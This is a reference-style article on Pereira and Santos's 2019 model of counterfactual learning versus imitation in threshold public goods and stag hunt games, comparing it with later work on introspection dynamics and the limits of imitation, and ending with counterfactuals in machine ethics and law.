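# Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos on counterfactual thinking and the evolution of cooperation

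## The question and the game

Counterfactual thinking is reasoning about how things would have turned out if a past event had gone differently. In *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos (2019) asked how it affects cooperation in a population of self-interested agents. In their mathematical model, some agents learn by comparing their payoff with what they would have received from the other choice, and the rest learn by copying agents who do well. When the shared task needs a minimum number of contributors, a small share of counterfactual learners is enough to bring the whole population to a high level of cooperation. Without such a minimum, the population hardly cooperates with either way of learning.

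Pereira and Santos came to the problem from different fields. Pereira, an emeritus professor of computer science at NOVA University Lisbon, works on logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from a program made up of logical statements, and on machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral reasoning. Academia Europaea's *Luís Moniz Pereira* also lists evolutionary game theory among his subjects. This is the main field of Santos, who models how cooperation, trust and social norms arise. Santos is a full professor at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and, according to the institute's *Francisco Correia dos Santos*, now also a vice-rector of the University of Lisbon.

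### Why defection wins in a public goods game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its classical form the players are rational, and the theorist looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player would gain by changing alone. Evolutionary game theory does not require rational players. It studies how a population changes over time as behaviours that earn more become more common. How much a behaviour earns depends on how many others show it.

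The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the idea to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. Where females outnumber males, the average male leaves more descendants than the average female, so a tendency to produce sons spreads until the numbers even out. The "evolution" can also be cultural, with beliefs and norms changing as people learn from one another. Pereira and Santos use the theory in this cultural sense, with agents that revise what they do rather than breed or die.

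The usual model of a shared task is the public goods game. Each of the N members of a group decides whether to pay a cost c into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by an enhancement factor F and split equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Those who pay are contributors, or cooperators, and those who don't are defectors.

A single contribution adds Fc to the pool, but only Fc/N returns to the member who made it. If F is smaller than N, this is less than c, and the contributor loses money. The loss is the same whatever the other members do, so a self-interested member never pays. But if all members reason this way, they all end up with nothing, whereas each would have gained (F − 1)c if everyone had paid. The evolutionary version has the same outcome without any reasoning. Within any one group, a defector earns exactly c more than a contributor, because both receive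 the same share but only the contributor has paid, so defection spreads if more successful strategies spread.

### The stag hunt

In the two-person stag hunt, each hunter chooses to go after a stag or a hare. Pereira and Santos give the hare a payoff of 3, whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who goes after the stag gets 4 if the other hunter does too, and 0 otherwise.

This game has two equilibria: both hunters go for the stag, or both go for hares. If the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in yields 4, while hunting hares yields 3. If the other hunter goes for a hare, hunting the stag alone yields 0, so hunting hares is better. Neither hunter can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates, as players can in a public goods game. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other hunter will do. The stag is the better bet only if the chance that the other hunter also goes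 for it is above three in four, so two hunters who doubt each other will settle for hares and get 3 each instead of 4.

Biologists who study cooperation distinguish two kinds of difficulty. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* contrasts altruism, which is hard to keep stable because cheats do better, with mutually beneficial behaviour, which is stable once everyone does it but hard to start because the first individual to try it gains nothing.

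*Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) extended the stag hunt to larger groups. One of its examples comes from Etosha National Park in Namibia, where lionesses hunt in formation. Two lionesses, the wings, rush a group of prey from either side and drive it towards one or two others waiting in the centre. This way of hunting requires at least three lionesses and works better with four.

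To capture this, Pacheco and colleagues added a threshold M to the public goods game, so that the pool produces nothing unless at least M members contribute. If j members contribute, a defector receives jFc/N when j is at least M, and nothing otherwise. A contributor receives the same amount minus c, and so loses the whole contribution when the group falls short. Setting M to 1 gives the plain public goods game. The two hunters' game is also a special case. With N = 2, M = 2, c = 3 and F = 4/3, the payoffs are 1 for a joint hunt, −3 for a lone stag hunter and 0 for a hare hunter, which are the payoffs above minus 3.

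### Six agents, three needed

Pereira and Santos ran their main example with groups of six (N = 6), a threshold of three (M = 3), an enhancement factor of 5.5 and a cost of 1. Each contribution to a successful group is therefore worth 5.5/6, or about 0.917, to every member. The effect of contributing on an agent's payoff depends on how many of the other five contribute.

| Others who contribute | Payoff if the agent defects | Payoff if the agent contributes | Change from contributing |
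|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.75 | +1.75 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.667 | −0.083 |
| 4 | 3.667 | 3.583 | −0.083 |
| 5 | 4.583 | 4.5 | −0.083 |

An agent gains by contributing only if its contribution completes the threshold. If fewer than two others contribute, the agent's contribution is wasted. If three or more do, the group succeeds anyway, and the agent does slightly better by free riding, as in the plain public goods game. In that game, where M = 1, every value in the last column would be −0.083.

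A single group has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody contributes, and anyone who contributed alone would lose 1. In the other, exactly three members contribute and three ride free. Each contributor would fall from 1.75 to 0 by dropping out, and each free rider would lose a little by joining in. Full cooperation gives every member 4.5, but it is not an equilibrium because any one of the six could defect and get 4.583. In the hunters' version, by contrast, both going for the stag was stable. Pacheco and colleagues compare such cases to three people in a boat that needs two rowers. If two are already rowing, the third would rather sit back, but if only one is rowing, the third does better to row too.

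Because F = 5.5 is so close to the group size, an agent who free rides on a successful group saves only a twelfth of the contribution. With F = 4, free riding would save a third of it, and the agent who brings the group to the threshold would gain 1 instead of 1.75. The temptation to free ride is therefore weak in the 2019 example, and the main obstacle is getting enough agents to contribute at the same time.

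Agents in the model do not stay in one group, and they do not know in advance how many of their groupmates will contribute. Each agent's payoff is an average over all the groups it might randomly join. In a very large population where one agent in ten contributes, an agent usually has at most one contributing groupmate, and contributing changes its payoff by −0.79 on average. If half of the population contributes, often exactly two groupmates contribute, and the average change is +0.32. If nine in ten contribute, the average change is −0.07, because almost every group succeeds without the extra contribution.

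Contributing therefore leaves a player better off only in the middle of the range. Pacheco and colleagues proved the general result for infinitely large populations. If F is below N but not too low, a population that starts above a critical share of contributors settles into a lasting mixture of contributors and defectors. Contributors disappear if the population starts below that share, or from any starting point if F is too low.

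### Learning by imitation

The payoffs show which behaviour does better in a given population. How the population moves from there depends on how its agents learn. In most evolutionary models they learn by imitation, also known as social learning, and Pereira and Santos took over a standard form of it from Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. One agent at a time revises its behaviour. It meets another agent at random and compares the other's average payoff with its own. It then copies the other's behaviour with probability

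1 / (1 + exp(−β × (the other's payoff − its own payoff))).

An agent is more likely to copy another agent the better that agent is doing. The payoff sensitivity, β, sets how strongly payoffs affect this choice. At β = 0 they have no effect, and the agent is equally likely to copy the other's behaviour or keep its own. As β grows, payoffs matter more, until an agent always copies someone who does better and never someone who does worse. At values in between, an agent sometimes mistakenly adopts a behaviour that earns less.

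Pereira and Santos set β at 5 and the population size, Z, at 50. If the population has only one contributor and the threshold is three, no group can succeed, so the contributor earns −1 and everybody else earns 0. When the contributor revises, it copies the defector it meets with probability 0.993. A revising defector who meets the contributor copies it with probability 0.007. Allowing for how likely each meeting is, the contributor is about 148 times as likely to become a defector at the next revision as to be copied. Three contributors are hardly better off, even though three are enough for a group to succeed, because each of them is in a group with both of the others less than 1 percent of the time.

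Imitation compares the payoffs of two different agents, and the gap between them is not what either would gain by switching. In the plain public goods game, according to a formula in Pacheco and colleagues' paper, defectors in a population of 50 earn on average 0.177 more than contributors (again with N = 6, F = 5.5 and c = 1), but an agent who stopped contributing would gain only 0.083. The two numbers differ because a contributor cannot be its own groupmate, so the 49 agents it can be grouped with include one contributor fewer than the 49 a defector can be grouped with. Imitators in a small population therefore respond to a gap that overstates what they would gain by defecting. At β = 5, a contributor who meets a defector copies it about 71 percent of the time, whereas a gap of 0.083 would reduce that to about 60 percent.

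Agents who learn only by imitation also cannot adopt a behaviour that nobody shows. Once the last contributor has switched to defecting, the whole population keeps defecting, however much its members would gain by contributing together. A population made up only of contributors stays unchanged for the same reason. Traulsen and colleagues found that imitation in a finite population always ends in one of these two uniform states, even in games where theory for infinite populations predicts a stable mixture, though this can take extremely long.

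Modellers therefore add mutation, a small chance μ that an agent changes its behaviour regardless of payoffs, which can represent experimentation or error. Mutation lets a population leave a uniform state, so modellers can calculate the share of time it spends at each level of cooperation over the long run. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, add mutation for this reason when they compare imitation with rules in which an agent looks only at its own payoffs. Without it, they could calculate only the odds that an imitating population ends in one uniform state or the other.

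Pereira and Santos set the mutation rate μ at 0.01. They write that a mutating agent adopts a random strategy, which would leave it unchanged half the time because there are only two strategies. In their equations, however, a mutating agent always switches, so there is twice as much mutation as the description suggests. Under the equations, a population of 50 defectors gains its first contributor after about 100 revisions on average. Mutation remains the main source of contributors while they are rare. When there is one contributor, mutation adds a second in about one revision in 100, and imitation does so in about one in 7,500. A counterfactual learner does not have to wait for a mutation, because it can work out the payoff it would have received by contributing even when nobody around it contributes.

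## How counterfactual learning works and what the 2019 model found

### The rule

Pereira and Santos compare counterfactual learning to debugging: after a poor result, the agent works out what it should have done instead.

Let f_C(k) and f_D(k) be the average payoffs of a contributor and a defector when the population has k contributors. A defector compares f_D(k), which it earns now, with f_C(k+1), which it would earn by contributing. The count goes up by one because the agent itself would be the extra contributor. In the same way, a contributor compares f_C(k) with f_D(k−1). The agent then switches with probability

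1 / (1 + exp(−β × (payoff from the other choice − current payoff))).

This is the S-shaped function that imitators use, with the agent's own hypothetical payoff in place of another agent's actual one. Everyone else's behaviour stays fixed in the comparison. In a population of 50, if k of the other 49 agents contribute, a defector would gain f_C(k+1) − f_D(k) by contributing too. With a threshold of three, this gain is positive only when between 15 and 38 of the others contribute.

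Pereira and Santos credit reasoning with introducing behaviour that nobody in the population shows. But in a population of defectors, an agent that reasons correctly finds that it would lose 1 by contributing. At β = 5, it contributes by mistake with probability 0.007.

The rule assumes that agents know the payoffs of both choices. Pereira and Santos call this a strong assumption, and they treat β as covering errors in the agents' guesses. An agent could not learn these payoffs from one round in one group, because they are averages over all the groups it might join. The agents are also self-interested and do not consider how others might react.

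Pereira and Santos mention cleverer versions of counterfactual learning that they do not model. An agent could look for a choice that improves its own payoff without hurting its co-player, who might otherwise retaliate. It could also allow for the co-player being a counterfactual thinker too, or reason to some depth about the co-player's thoughts. Such an agent might see that several defectors would all gain if they started contributing together. The learner they model only considers changing its own choice, so I don't accept their suggestion that counterfactual thinking lets agents reason about which equilibrium has the higher payoff.

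### An older rule under several names

Pereira and Santos describe their rule as a simple form of myopic best response. A best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the others are doing, and it is myopic if the agent ignores what the others will do next. Under this rule, the agent only tends towards the best response, and β sets how strongly.

With two choices, the rule is equivalent to picking each one with a probability proportional to exp(β × its payoff), whatever the agent did before. Economists call this logit response or log-linear learning. For the S-shaped function, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, cite Lawrence Blume's 1993 paper on the statistical mechanics of strategic interaction, among others. (Their co-author is Fernando P. Santos, not Francisco C. Santos.)

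Couto, Giaimo and Hilbe (2022) gave the same comparison another name in *Introspection dynamics*, where they presented it as a simple model of counterfactual learning for asymmetric games, in which players differ in their options or payoffs. Imitation works poorly in such games because a choice that gives one player a high payoff may not suit another. In introspection dynamics, the same players usually meet repeatedly, and each compares the payoffs of its own choices against those opponents, whereas the 2019 learner compares average payoffs over randomly formed groups.

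Several models now belong to this family. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025) applies the rule to repeated games between players who may have different sets of strategies. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) argues that the rule is psychologically plausible because people can weigh alternatives and make rough choices when there are too many details to consider.

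### The 2019 results

Pereira and Santos compared the two learning rules in their main example, with 50 agents, a threshold of three, β = 5 and μ = 0.01. They calculated the learning gradient, which is the chance that the number of contributors rises by one at the next revision minus the chance that it falls by one. Under both rules, the population has a tipping point, like the critical share of contributors in Pacheco and colleagues' model, and above it a lasting mixture of contributors and defectors. The tipping point is lower under counterfactual learning.

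They then calculated the long-run distribution, the share of time that the population spends at each number of contributors. Imitators spend most of their time at low levels of cooperation, while counterfactual learners spend most of theirs in the mixture. On average, about 1 percent of the imitators contribute, against 68 percent of the counterfactual learners. Pereira and Santos plot the distributions as curves but don't give these averages. The averages, and any figures below that aren't credited to a paper, are this reference's own calculations from the model's equations.

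Populations take a very long time to reach these long-run outcomes, however. If nobody contributes at the start, 50 counterfactual learners need about ten million revisions on average to reach high cooperation, or about 200,000 per agent. If 70 percent of imitators contribute at the start, the share stays near that level for tens of millions of revisions before cooperation collapses. Over any shorter period, the outcome depends mostly on whether a population starts above or below the tipping point.

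Pereira and Santos also tested a mix of the two rules, in which each revision follows imitation with probability χ and counterfactual learning otherwise. They report that a "tiny prevalence" of counterfactual learning is enough to produce high cooperation, and suggest that a few artificial agents could have this effect among human imitators. But every agent in this test uses both rules at different times, and they leave a model with separate imitators and counterfactual learners to future work.

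They also do not state the threshold for the mixed case. If it is three, with everything else unchanged, cooperation requires a fairly large share of counterfactual learning. When one revision in ten is counterfactual, the population still has almost no contributors in the long run. When three in ten are, it spends about half of its time at high cooperation, and when four in ten are, about 95 percent.

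Pereira and Santos later plotted the mixed case for thresholds of two, four and six, and described the effect as more evident when the threshold is higher. The 2019 equations do not support this for a threshold of six, which requires everyone in the group to contribute. At that threshold, an agent gains by contributing only if at least 36 of the other 49 agents do so. Even if all learning is counterfactual, fewer than 2 percent of agents contribute in the long run.

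### Why the tipping point is lower

A population of counterfactual learners can move towards cooperation even when every member would do better by defecting. Suppose 12 of the 50 agents contribute. A defector would lose 0.18 by contributing, but one who is revising switches by mistake with probability 0.29. A contributor would gain 0.27 by defecting, and one who is revising switches with probability 0.79. But 38 of the agents are defectors, so the agent who revises is usually a defector. As a result, the number of contributors rises with probability 0.22 and falls with probability 0.19.

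Mistakes have no such effect on imitators. An imitator can change its behaviour only if it meets someone who behaves differently, and the chance that a defector is revising and meets a contributor equals the chance that a contributor is revising and meets a defector. Whether cooperation grows therefore depends only on whether contributors or defectors earn more.

Once most players contribute, counterfactual learners' mistakes hinder cooperation. With 34 contributors, a defector would still gain 0.14 by contributing. But contributors outnumber defectors by about two to one, and enough of them stop contributing by mistake to keep their number from rising further.

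Letting β grow until counterfactual learners make no mistakes separates the effect of reasoning from that of mistakes. The table gives the share of contributors at the tipping point and in the lasting mixture when there is no mutation.

| Way of learning | Tipping point, very large population | Mixture, very large population | Tipping point, 50 agents | Mixture, 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30% | 80% | 33% | 70% |
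| Counterfactual, no mistakes | 30% | 80% | 29% | 78% |
| Counterfactual, β = 5 | 24% | 68% | 23% | 68% |

In a very large population, the gap between contributors' and defectors' payoffs equals what an agent would gain by switching. Counterfactual learners who make no mistakes therefore have the same tipping point and mixture as imitators, so the whole difference at β = 5 comes from mistakes. These mistakes make high cooperation easier to reach, but the population settles at a lower level of cooperation.

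In a population of 50, counterfactual reasoning itself also helps cooperation, because counterfactual learners avoid the overstated payoff gap that imitators respond to. Even without mistakes, they have a lower tipping point and a more cooperative mixture than imitators. Mistakes lower the tipping point further, from 29 to 23 percent, and this drop makes up most of the difference from imitation.

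### The long-run distribution

Without mutation, the long-run distribution of counterfactual learners has an exact formula. Over a long time, the population goes from k to k+1 contributors as often as it goes back. A defector who considers joining k contributors and a contributor who considers leaving a total of k+1 make the same comparison in opposite directions. The chance of the upward step, divided by the chance of the step back, is therefore

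(Z − k) / (k + 1) × exp(β × [f_C(k+1) − f_D(k)]).

Multiplying these ratios together, starting from zero contributors, gives the share of time s(k) that the population spends with k contributors:

s(k) is proportional to binomial(Z, k) × exp(β × sum over i from 0 to k−1 of [f_C(i+1) − f_D(i)]).

The binomial factor is the number of ways to choose which k of the Z agents contribute. With 50 agents, there is one way for nobody to contribute and about 4.9 trillion ways for 34 to do so. If agents ignored their payoffs and tossed coins, every arrangement would be equally common, and about half the population would usually contribute. The binomial factor therefore favours mixed populations whatever the game.

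The sum in the exponent adds up what each new contributor gains as the number of contributors rises from zero to k. For a single group with J contributors, the sum is JFc/N − Jc if the group reaches the threshold and −Jc if it does not. Both are negative when F is smaller than N. The sum for the population is Z/N times the average of this amount over all possible groups, so it is negative too. The payoffs therefore lower the probability of every level of cooperation relative to that of a population without contributors, whatever the threshold. They still affect which mixed populations are most common, and at β = 5 they move the peak from 25 contributors to 34.

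At that peak, the binomial factor adds 29.2 to the exponent and the payoffs subtract 19.4. The population therefore has 34 contributors about 18,000 times as often as it has none. At β = 10, the peak is at 36 contributors, where the binomial factor adds 27.6 and the payoffs subtract 36.4, so the population spends nearly all its time with no contributors. The change occurs at a β of about 8. Without mutation, then, agents who respond more accurately to their payoffs cooperate less.

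Mutation changes this result because a mutating agent is just as likely to contribute when it will lose a lot, while the mistakes that β allows become rarer as the loss grows. With μ = 0.01 and β = 10, the amount that payoffs subtract at 36 contributors falls from 36.4 to about 4.2, and cooperation prevails again.

Cooperation would prevail even if agents made no mistakes apart from mutations. The outcome would then depend on how many steps a population has to take against its members' interests, and no longer on how much each step harms those interests. It takes 15 such steps to get from full defection to the point where contributing becomes advantageous, and 24 to go back from the cooperative mixture.

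*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) also treats mutation separately from payoff errors. It gives an exact formula for long-run behaviour with both, but only for games in which a player's gain from switching does not depend on what the others do, so the formula does not cover the stag hunt.

Reasoning alone would never get a population out of full defection, because each agent would correctly conclude that contributing would not benefit it. Only mistakes and mutation can move the population out of that state. Once enough agents contribute for the next one to gain by joining them, reasoning keeps cooperation well above the level that choosing at random would produce.

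### Noisy learning in stag hunts

Couto and colleagues studied the effect of errors directly, mostly in two-player games with introspection dynamics. They derived a formula for how often two players who are equally sensitive to payoffs end up with each pair of choices. In the hunters' game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, these frequencies are proportional to exp(β) for joint stag hunts, exp(3β) for joint hare hunts, and 1 for each of the two mismatched outcomes, where β is the players' sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0, both hunt the stag a quarter of the time. At β = 1, both hunt the stag 11 percent of the time and both hunt hares 81 percent of the time. At β = 5, both hunt the stag about once in 22,000 rounds. Pereira and Santos use this game to introduce their model, but counterfactual learning almost always leads to its worse equilibrium unless the hunters respond only weakly to payoffs.

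This happens in stag hunts where defection is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Against a partner who does each half the time, hunting hares yields 3 and hunting the stag yields 2 on average. In stag hunts where cooperation is risk-dominant, Couto and colleagues found that more sensitive players instead cooperate more.

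Couto and colleagues found that where defection is risk-dominant, one noisy learner can help both players, because the pair sometimes settles on joint cooperation and often avoids mismatches. They then let sensitivity evolve, with higher earners leaving more offspring. In one such stag hunt, sensitivity rose from zero to about 3, and the population then split into two groups. One group came to choose almost at random, while the other responded closely to what its opponents did. Average payoffs fell at first but eventually rose.

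## When counterfactual learning helps cooperation and when it harms it

### The case without a threshold

Pereira and Santos say the two ways of learning give equivalent results when the game has no threshold (M = 1). They report confirming this but show no data. The claim sounds plausible, because without a threshold both kinds of learner should drift towards defection.

Their equations give a different answer at the settings of their main example. With F = 5.5 and N = 6, contributing always lowers an agent's payoff by 0.083, so no agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Foster and colleagues' paper on additive games shows that players' long-run choices are then independent of one another. At β = 5, each agent contributes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.417)), or about 40 percent of the time. Imitators with the same settings end up contributing about 2 percent of the time.

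Counterfactual learners contribute this often because the 0.083 each loses by contributing hardly affects their choices. Each would do slightly better by not contributing, but they all benefit when many make this mistake. The average counterfactual learner earns about 1.8, and the average imitator about 0.1. Imitators contribute less often because they respond to a larger payoff gap and, as contributors become rare, seldom meet one to copy by mistake.

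The two rules produce more similar results when F is lower. With F = 2, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.667, and the share of contributors falls to about 3 percent among counterfactual learners (4 percent with mutation) and about 1 percent among imitators. Pereira and Santos may have run their check with values like these. At their published settings, replacing imitation with counterfactual learning raises cooperation greatly even without a threshold, from 2 to 40 percent, and raises it more with a threshold of three, from 1 to 68 percent.

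### Too much counterfactual learning

In *Counterfactual Thinking in Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation*, Fernandes, Santos and Paiva (2024) found that even when a little counterfactual learning helps cooperation, more of it often does not help further. (Santos is the co-author of the 2019 model.) They let every agent use both imitation and counterfactual learning, as in the 2019 test of mixed learning, and varied the share of revisions that were counterfactual. Their populations had 50 agents who played in groups of 10, with β = 5 for imitation and β = 1 for counterfactual learning. With a threshold of six and F = 8.5, cooperation rose steeply to a peak as counterfactual learning became more common. After the peak, the share of contributors fell gently, while the share of groups that reached the threshold fell more sharply.

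They then set the threshold at five and varied F from 1 to 15. When F was below the threshold, imitators hardly cooperated, and more counterfactual learning always led to more successful groups. When F was above the group size, counterfactual learning was mostly harmful. Small shares of counterfactual learning helped most when F was close to the group size, as in the 2019 example.

Agents can lose on average even when counterfactual learning makes more groups succeed. This happens when F = 2 and the threshold is five. If all learning is counterfactual, about 32 percent of agents contribute, and fewer than one group in five reaches the threshold. Contributors in the other groups lose their whole contribution, and the average agent loses about 0.12. If nobody contributed, everyone would earn 0.

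The decline after the peak comes largely from the low β. With F = 8.5, an agent in a group that would succeed without it would gain 0.15 by dropping out. At β = 1 it drops out with probability 0.54, only slightly above chance. An earlier thesis, *Stochastic Dynamics of Cooperation under Different Learning Rules* (Fernandes, 2021), explains the choice of β. Counterfactual learners can switch at any revision, whereas imitators must first meet someone who behaves differently, so Fernandes lowered β for the counterfactual learners to balance the two rules. But a lower β makes their choices more random rather than slowing them down.

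The table shows where a cooperative population of 50 settles under each rule, with groups of 10 and the 2024 paper's mutation rate of 0.02.

| Game | Imitation, β = 5 | Counterfactual, β = 1 | Counterfactual, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 6, F = 8.5 | 75% | 66% | 76% |
| Threshold of 5, F = 15 | 96% | 70% | 91% |

In the first game, counterfactual learners with β = 5 settle at about the same level of cooperation as imitators, so cooperation would hardly decline as they replaced imitators. If all learning were counterfactual, about 94 percent of groups would reach the threshold in the long run, compared with 77 percent at β = 1.

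In the second game, some of the harm remains at β = 5. When nearly everyone contributes, an imitator rarely meets a defector to copy, but a counterfactual learner can mistakenly stop contributing whenever it revises its strategy.

The low β also removes the tipping point. Fernandes and colleagues write that counterfactual learning "completely shatters" the coordination problem in the stag hunt. In the first game this is true at β = 1, where the number of contributors tends to rise from any level below 66 percent. At β = 5, the tipping point returns at about 40 percent. In his thesis, Fernandes had already warned that counterfactual learners can produce either pattern, depending on β.

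### Separate imitators and counterfactual learners

Fernandes and colleagues built a model in which some agents only imitate and others only learn counterfactually, which is needed to test the 2019 suggestion that a few artificial agents could steer human imitators. The model has 100 agents, groups of 10, a threshold of five, F = 10, a cost of 0.3 and β = 5 for everyone. Both kinds of agent play in the same groups, and a setting determines whether imitators copy anyone or only other imitators.

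Overall cooperation was highest when imitators outnumbered counterfactual learners, but the counterfactual learners then cooperated least. In his thesis, Fernandes found the same pattern in a collective-risk game, where members of a group that misses the threshold may lose what they have kept. When the risk of loss was 20 percent, cooperation peaked with 90 imitators and 10 counterfactual learners, although the counterfactual learners cooperated less in that mix than in any other.

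This happens because, when F equals the group size, a contribution to a group that succeeds anyway returns exactly what it cost, so a counterfactual learner has no reason to prefer either choice. If imitators already bring most groups past the threshold, counterfactual learners contribute only about half the time. In a population of only counterfactual learners, a single contribution decides whether the group succeeds in more cases, and about 65 percent of agents contribute. These learners are also noisier than β = 5 suggests, because a contribution cost of 0.3 scales down every payoff. They behave like learners with β = 1.5 in a game where contributing costs 1.

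The model gives the 2019 suggestion some support, since a minority of counterfactual learners can coexist with high cooperation among imitators. But the result depends on whom the imitators copy. When they could copy anyone, the share of counterfactual learners made little difference to cooperation. When they copied only one another, cooperation was low with very few counterfactual learners and rose steeply as their number grew. A few machines might therefore do little for cooperation if people did not imitate them. Fernandes and colleagues warn against generalising from these results, which cover only games where F is close to the group size.

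None of these studies tested people, and people may imitate less than the suggestion assumes. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), experiments often contradict the assumption that people simply copy more successful neighbours. Hou, She and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, discuss several such experiments, including one by Kirchkamp and Nagel in which people sometimes imitated others but seemed to learn mainly from their own experience. If people already learn partly from their own payoffs, adding a few counterfactual machines may change less than the 2019 model predicts.

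Hou and colleagues also modelled a mixture of imitation and learning from experience, on networks where players interact with their neighbours. A player who learns from experience tries the opposite behaviour for a while and keeps it if it yields a higher payoff. More of this learning usually made cooperation harder to establish, but longer trials reduced the harm. During a long trial, neighbours have time to copy the player, so someone who tries cooperating may end up with more cooperative neighbours. The counterfactual learner in the 2019 model would miss this benefit because it assumes that nobody else will change their behaviour. Learning from experience did promote cooperation when players experimented mainly while their payoffs were low.

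In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, every player uses both rules. Players choose their moves by introspection, while imitation slowly changes which moves they have available. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating benefits the other player at a cost to the cooperator, but players can also opt out for a small fixed payoff. Greater payoff sensitivity favours players who can cooperate or opt out but cannot defect. When two such players meet, cooperating carries no risk, because a player whose partner opts out also receives the fixed payoff. A lone contributor in the stag hunt has no such protection. Because every player in the hypergame model uses both rules, the model cannot show what a minority of introspective agents would do among imitators.

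### The ceiling on imitation

Foster and colleagues make a stronger case for counterfactual learning in *The Cooperation Ceiling*. They prove that if mutation favours neither choice, imitation cannot keep average cooperation above one half in any game where every defector earns more than every cooperator. The theorem covers the imitation rule of the 2019 model and the Moran process, in which a randomly chosen player copies another and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied.

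The proof starts from an imaginary population in which everyone always earns the same. Imitation then favours neither choice, so on average half of the players cooperate. With the real payoffs, defectors earn more, which makes every switch to cooperation less likely and every switch to defection more likely. To show that losing cooperators now cannot lead to more of them later, Foster and colleagues run two copies of the equal-payoff population with the same random draws. If one copy starts with all the cooperators of the other and perhaps some more, it always has at least as many cooperators. The real population therefore cannot average more cooperators than the imaginary one.

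The ceiling applies even when every player would gain by cooperating. In a public goods game where F is larger than the group size, a contributor gets back more than it contributed, but a defector in the same group still earns more, so imitators copy the defector.

Introspection has no such limit. Contributing an amount a would change a player's payoff by a(F/N − 1), which is positive exactly when F exceeds N. Average cooperation passes one half at that same threshold.

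Foster and colleagues checked this for populations of two to eight players. They tried 28,000 settings for the 2019 imitation rule and 28,000 for the Moran process, and none gave average cooperation above one half. Introspection exceeded one half in 90 percent of the settings with F above N and in none with F below N. The other 10 percent are probably the settings with β = 0, where players ignore payoffs and cooperate exactly half of the time. The 90 percent figure depends on which values they chose to test, so it doesn't measure how often introspection would succeed in practice.

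They also mixed imitators and counterfactual learners in a population of eight. When F was below N, adding counterfactual learners lowered cooperation. In the no-threshold example above, F is also below N, but counterfactual learning raises cooperation from 2 to 40 percent. The results differ because the imitators behave differently. Those in the mixed population followed the Moran process, and imitators who respond only weakly to payoffs stay close to 50 percent cooperation. Counterfactual learners who avoid a losing contribution can easily cooperate less than that. The imitators in the 2019 model respond strongly enough that almost all of them end up defecting, so even error-prone counterfactual learners cooperate more.

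### Why group size matters

For F above N, the two papers seem to disagree. Foster and colleagues find that introspection produces more cooperation than imitation can, while Fernandes and colleagues find that counterfactual learning mostly harms cooperation. The results differ because the whole population plays as one group in Foster and colleagues' model, while Fernandes and colleagues draw groups of 10 from a population of 50.

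Suppose that k of Z agents contribute and that groups of N form at random. A contributor has on average (N − 1)(k − 1)/(Z − 1) contributing groupmates, and a defector has (N − 1)k/(Z − 1). Counting its own contribution, a contributor is therefore in a group with 1 − (N − 1)/(Z − 1) more contributions than a defector's group. In a game without a threshold, each of these is worth Fc/N to every member, so contributors out-earn defectors only if

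(F/N) × (1 − (N − 1)/(Z − 1)) > 1.

When the whole population is one group, N equals Z and the left side is zero, so no value of F is high enough. With groups of 10, F must exceed 12.25 in a population of 50, 11 in a population of 100, and 10, the group size, in a very large population. *Dying to cooperate* describes a similar effect in stag hunts, where selection can reverse direction if the population is no larger than the group.

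A threshold does not lift the ceiling in a single group, because each defector still earns c more than each contributor. When groups are small compared with the population, contributors are in groups that reach the threshold more often than defectors are, and this can outweigh the cost of contributing. The theorem then no longer applies. Imitators in the 2019 example can therefore sustain a mixture with 70 percent contributors once they are past the tipping point.

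Whether counterfactual learning helps therefore depends partly on how much imitators would cooperate without it. In a single group, imitators average at most 50 percent cooperation, and counterfactual learners exceed that level once contributing is worthwhile. In Fernandes and colleagues' game with F = 15, imitators can settle at 96 percent, so counterfactual learners who sometimes drop out by mistake can only lower cooperation.

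## Counterfactuals and machine morality

In later work on law, Pereira, Santos and a third co-author call counterfactual reasoning a prerequisite for AI agents that judge legal cases. They also write that anyone who wants machines with moral capacity must learn to program them to build counterfactual scenarios. Their argument relies partly on the 2019 model and partly on how courts already reason.

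Lawyers often decide whether a defendant caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's action. If Joe blocks a fire exit with furniture and Judy dies because she cannot get out, this test makes Joe responsible, even though he did not start the fire. In a discrimination case, the court asks whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race in the same way. A machine that applied these tests would have to answer counterfactual questions in some form. This is a good argument for the prerequisite claim, but only for machines that judge by such standards, since a machine that obeys a fixed list of prohibitions may never need a counterfactual.

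### Morality in one agent and in a population

Pereira's books place counterfactuals within a larger programme on morality. He wrote *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016) with Ari Saptawijaya, a computer scientist at Universitas Indonesia. In a public talk, *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, Pereira (2021) said that the book covers two moral realms, "the cognitive and the populational". *Machine Ethics* (Pereira and Lopes, 2020), a book in the form of a dialogue, also discusses both how a single agent makes moral decisions and how morality evolves in societies.

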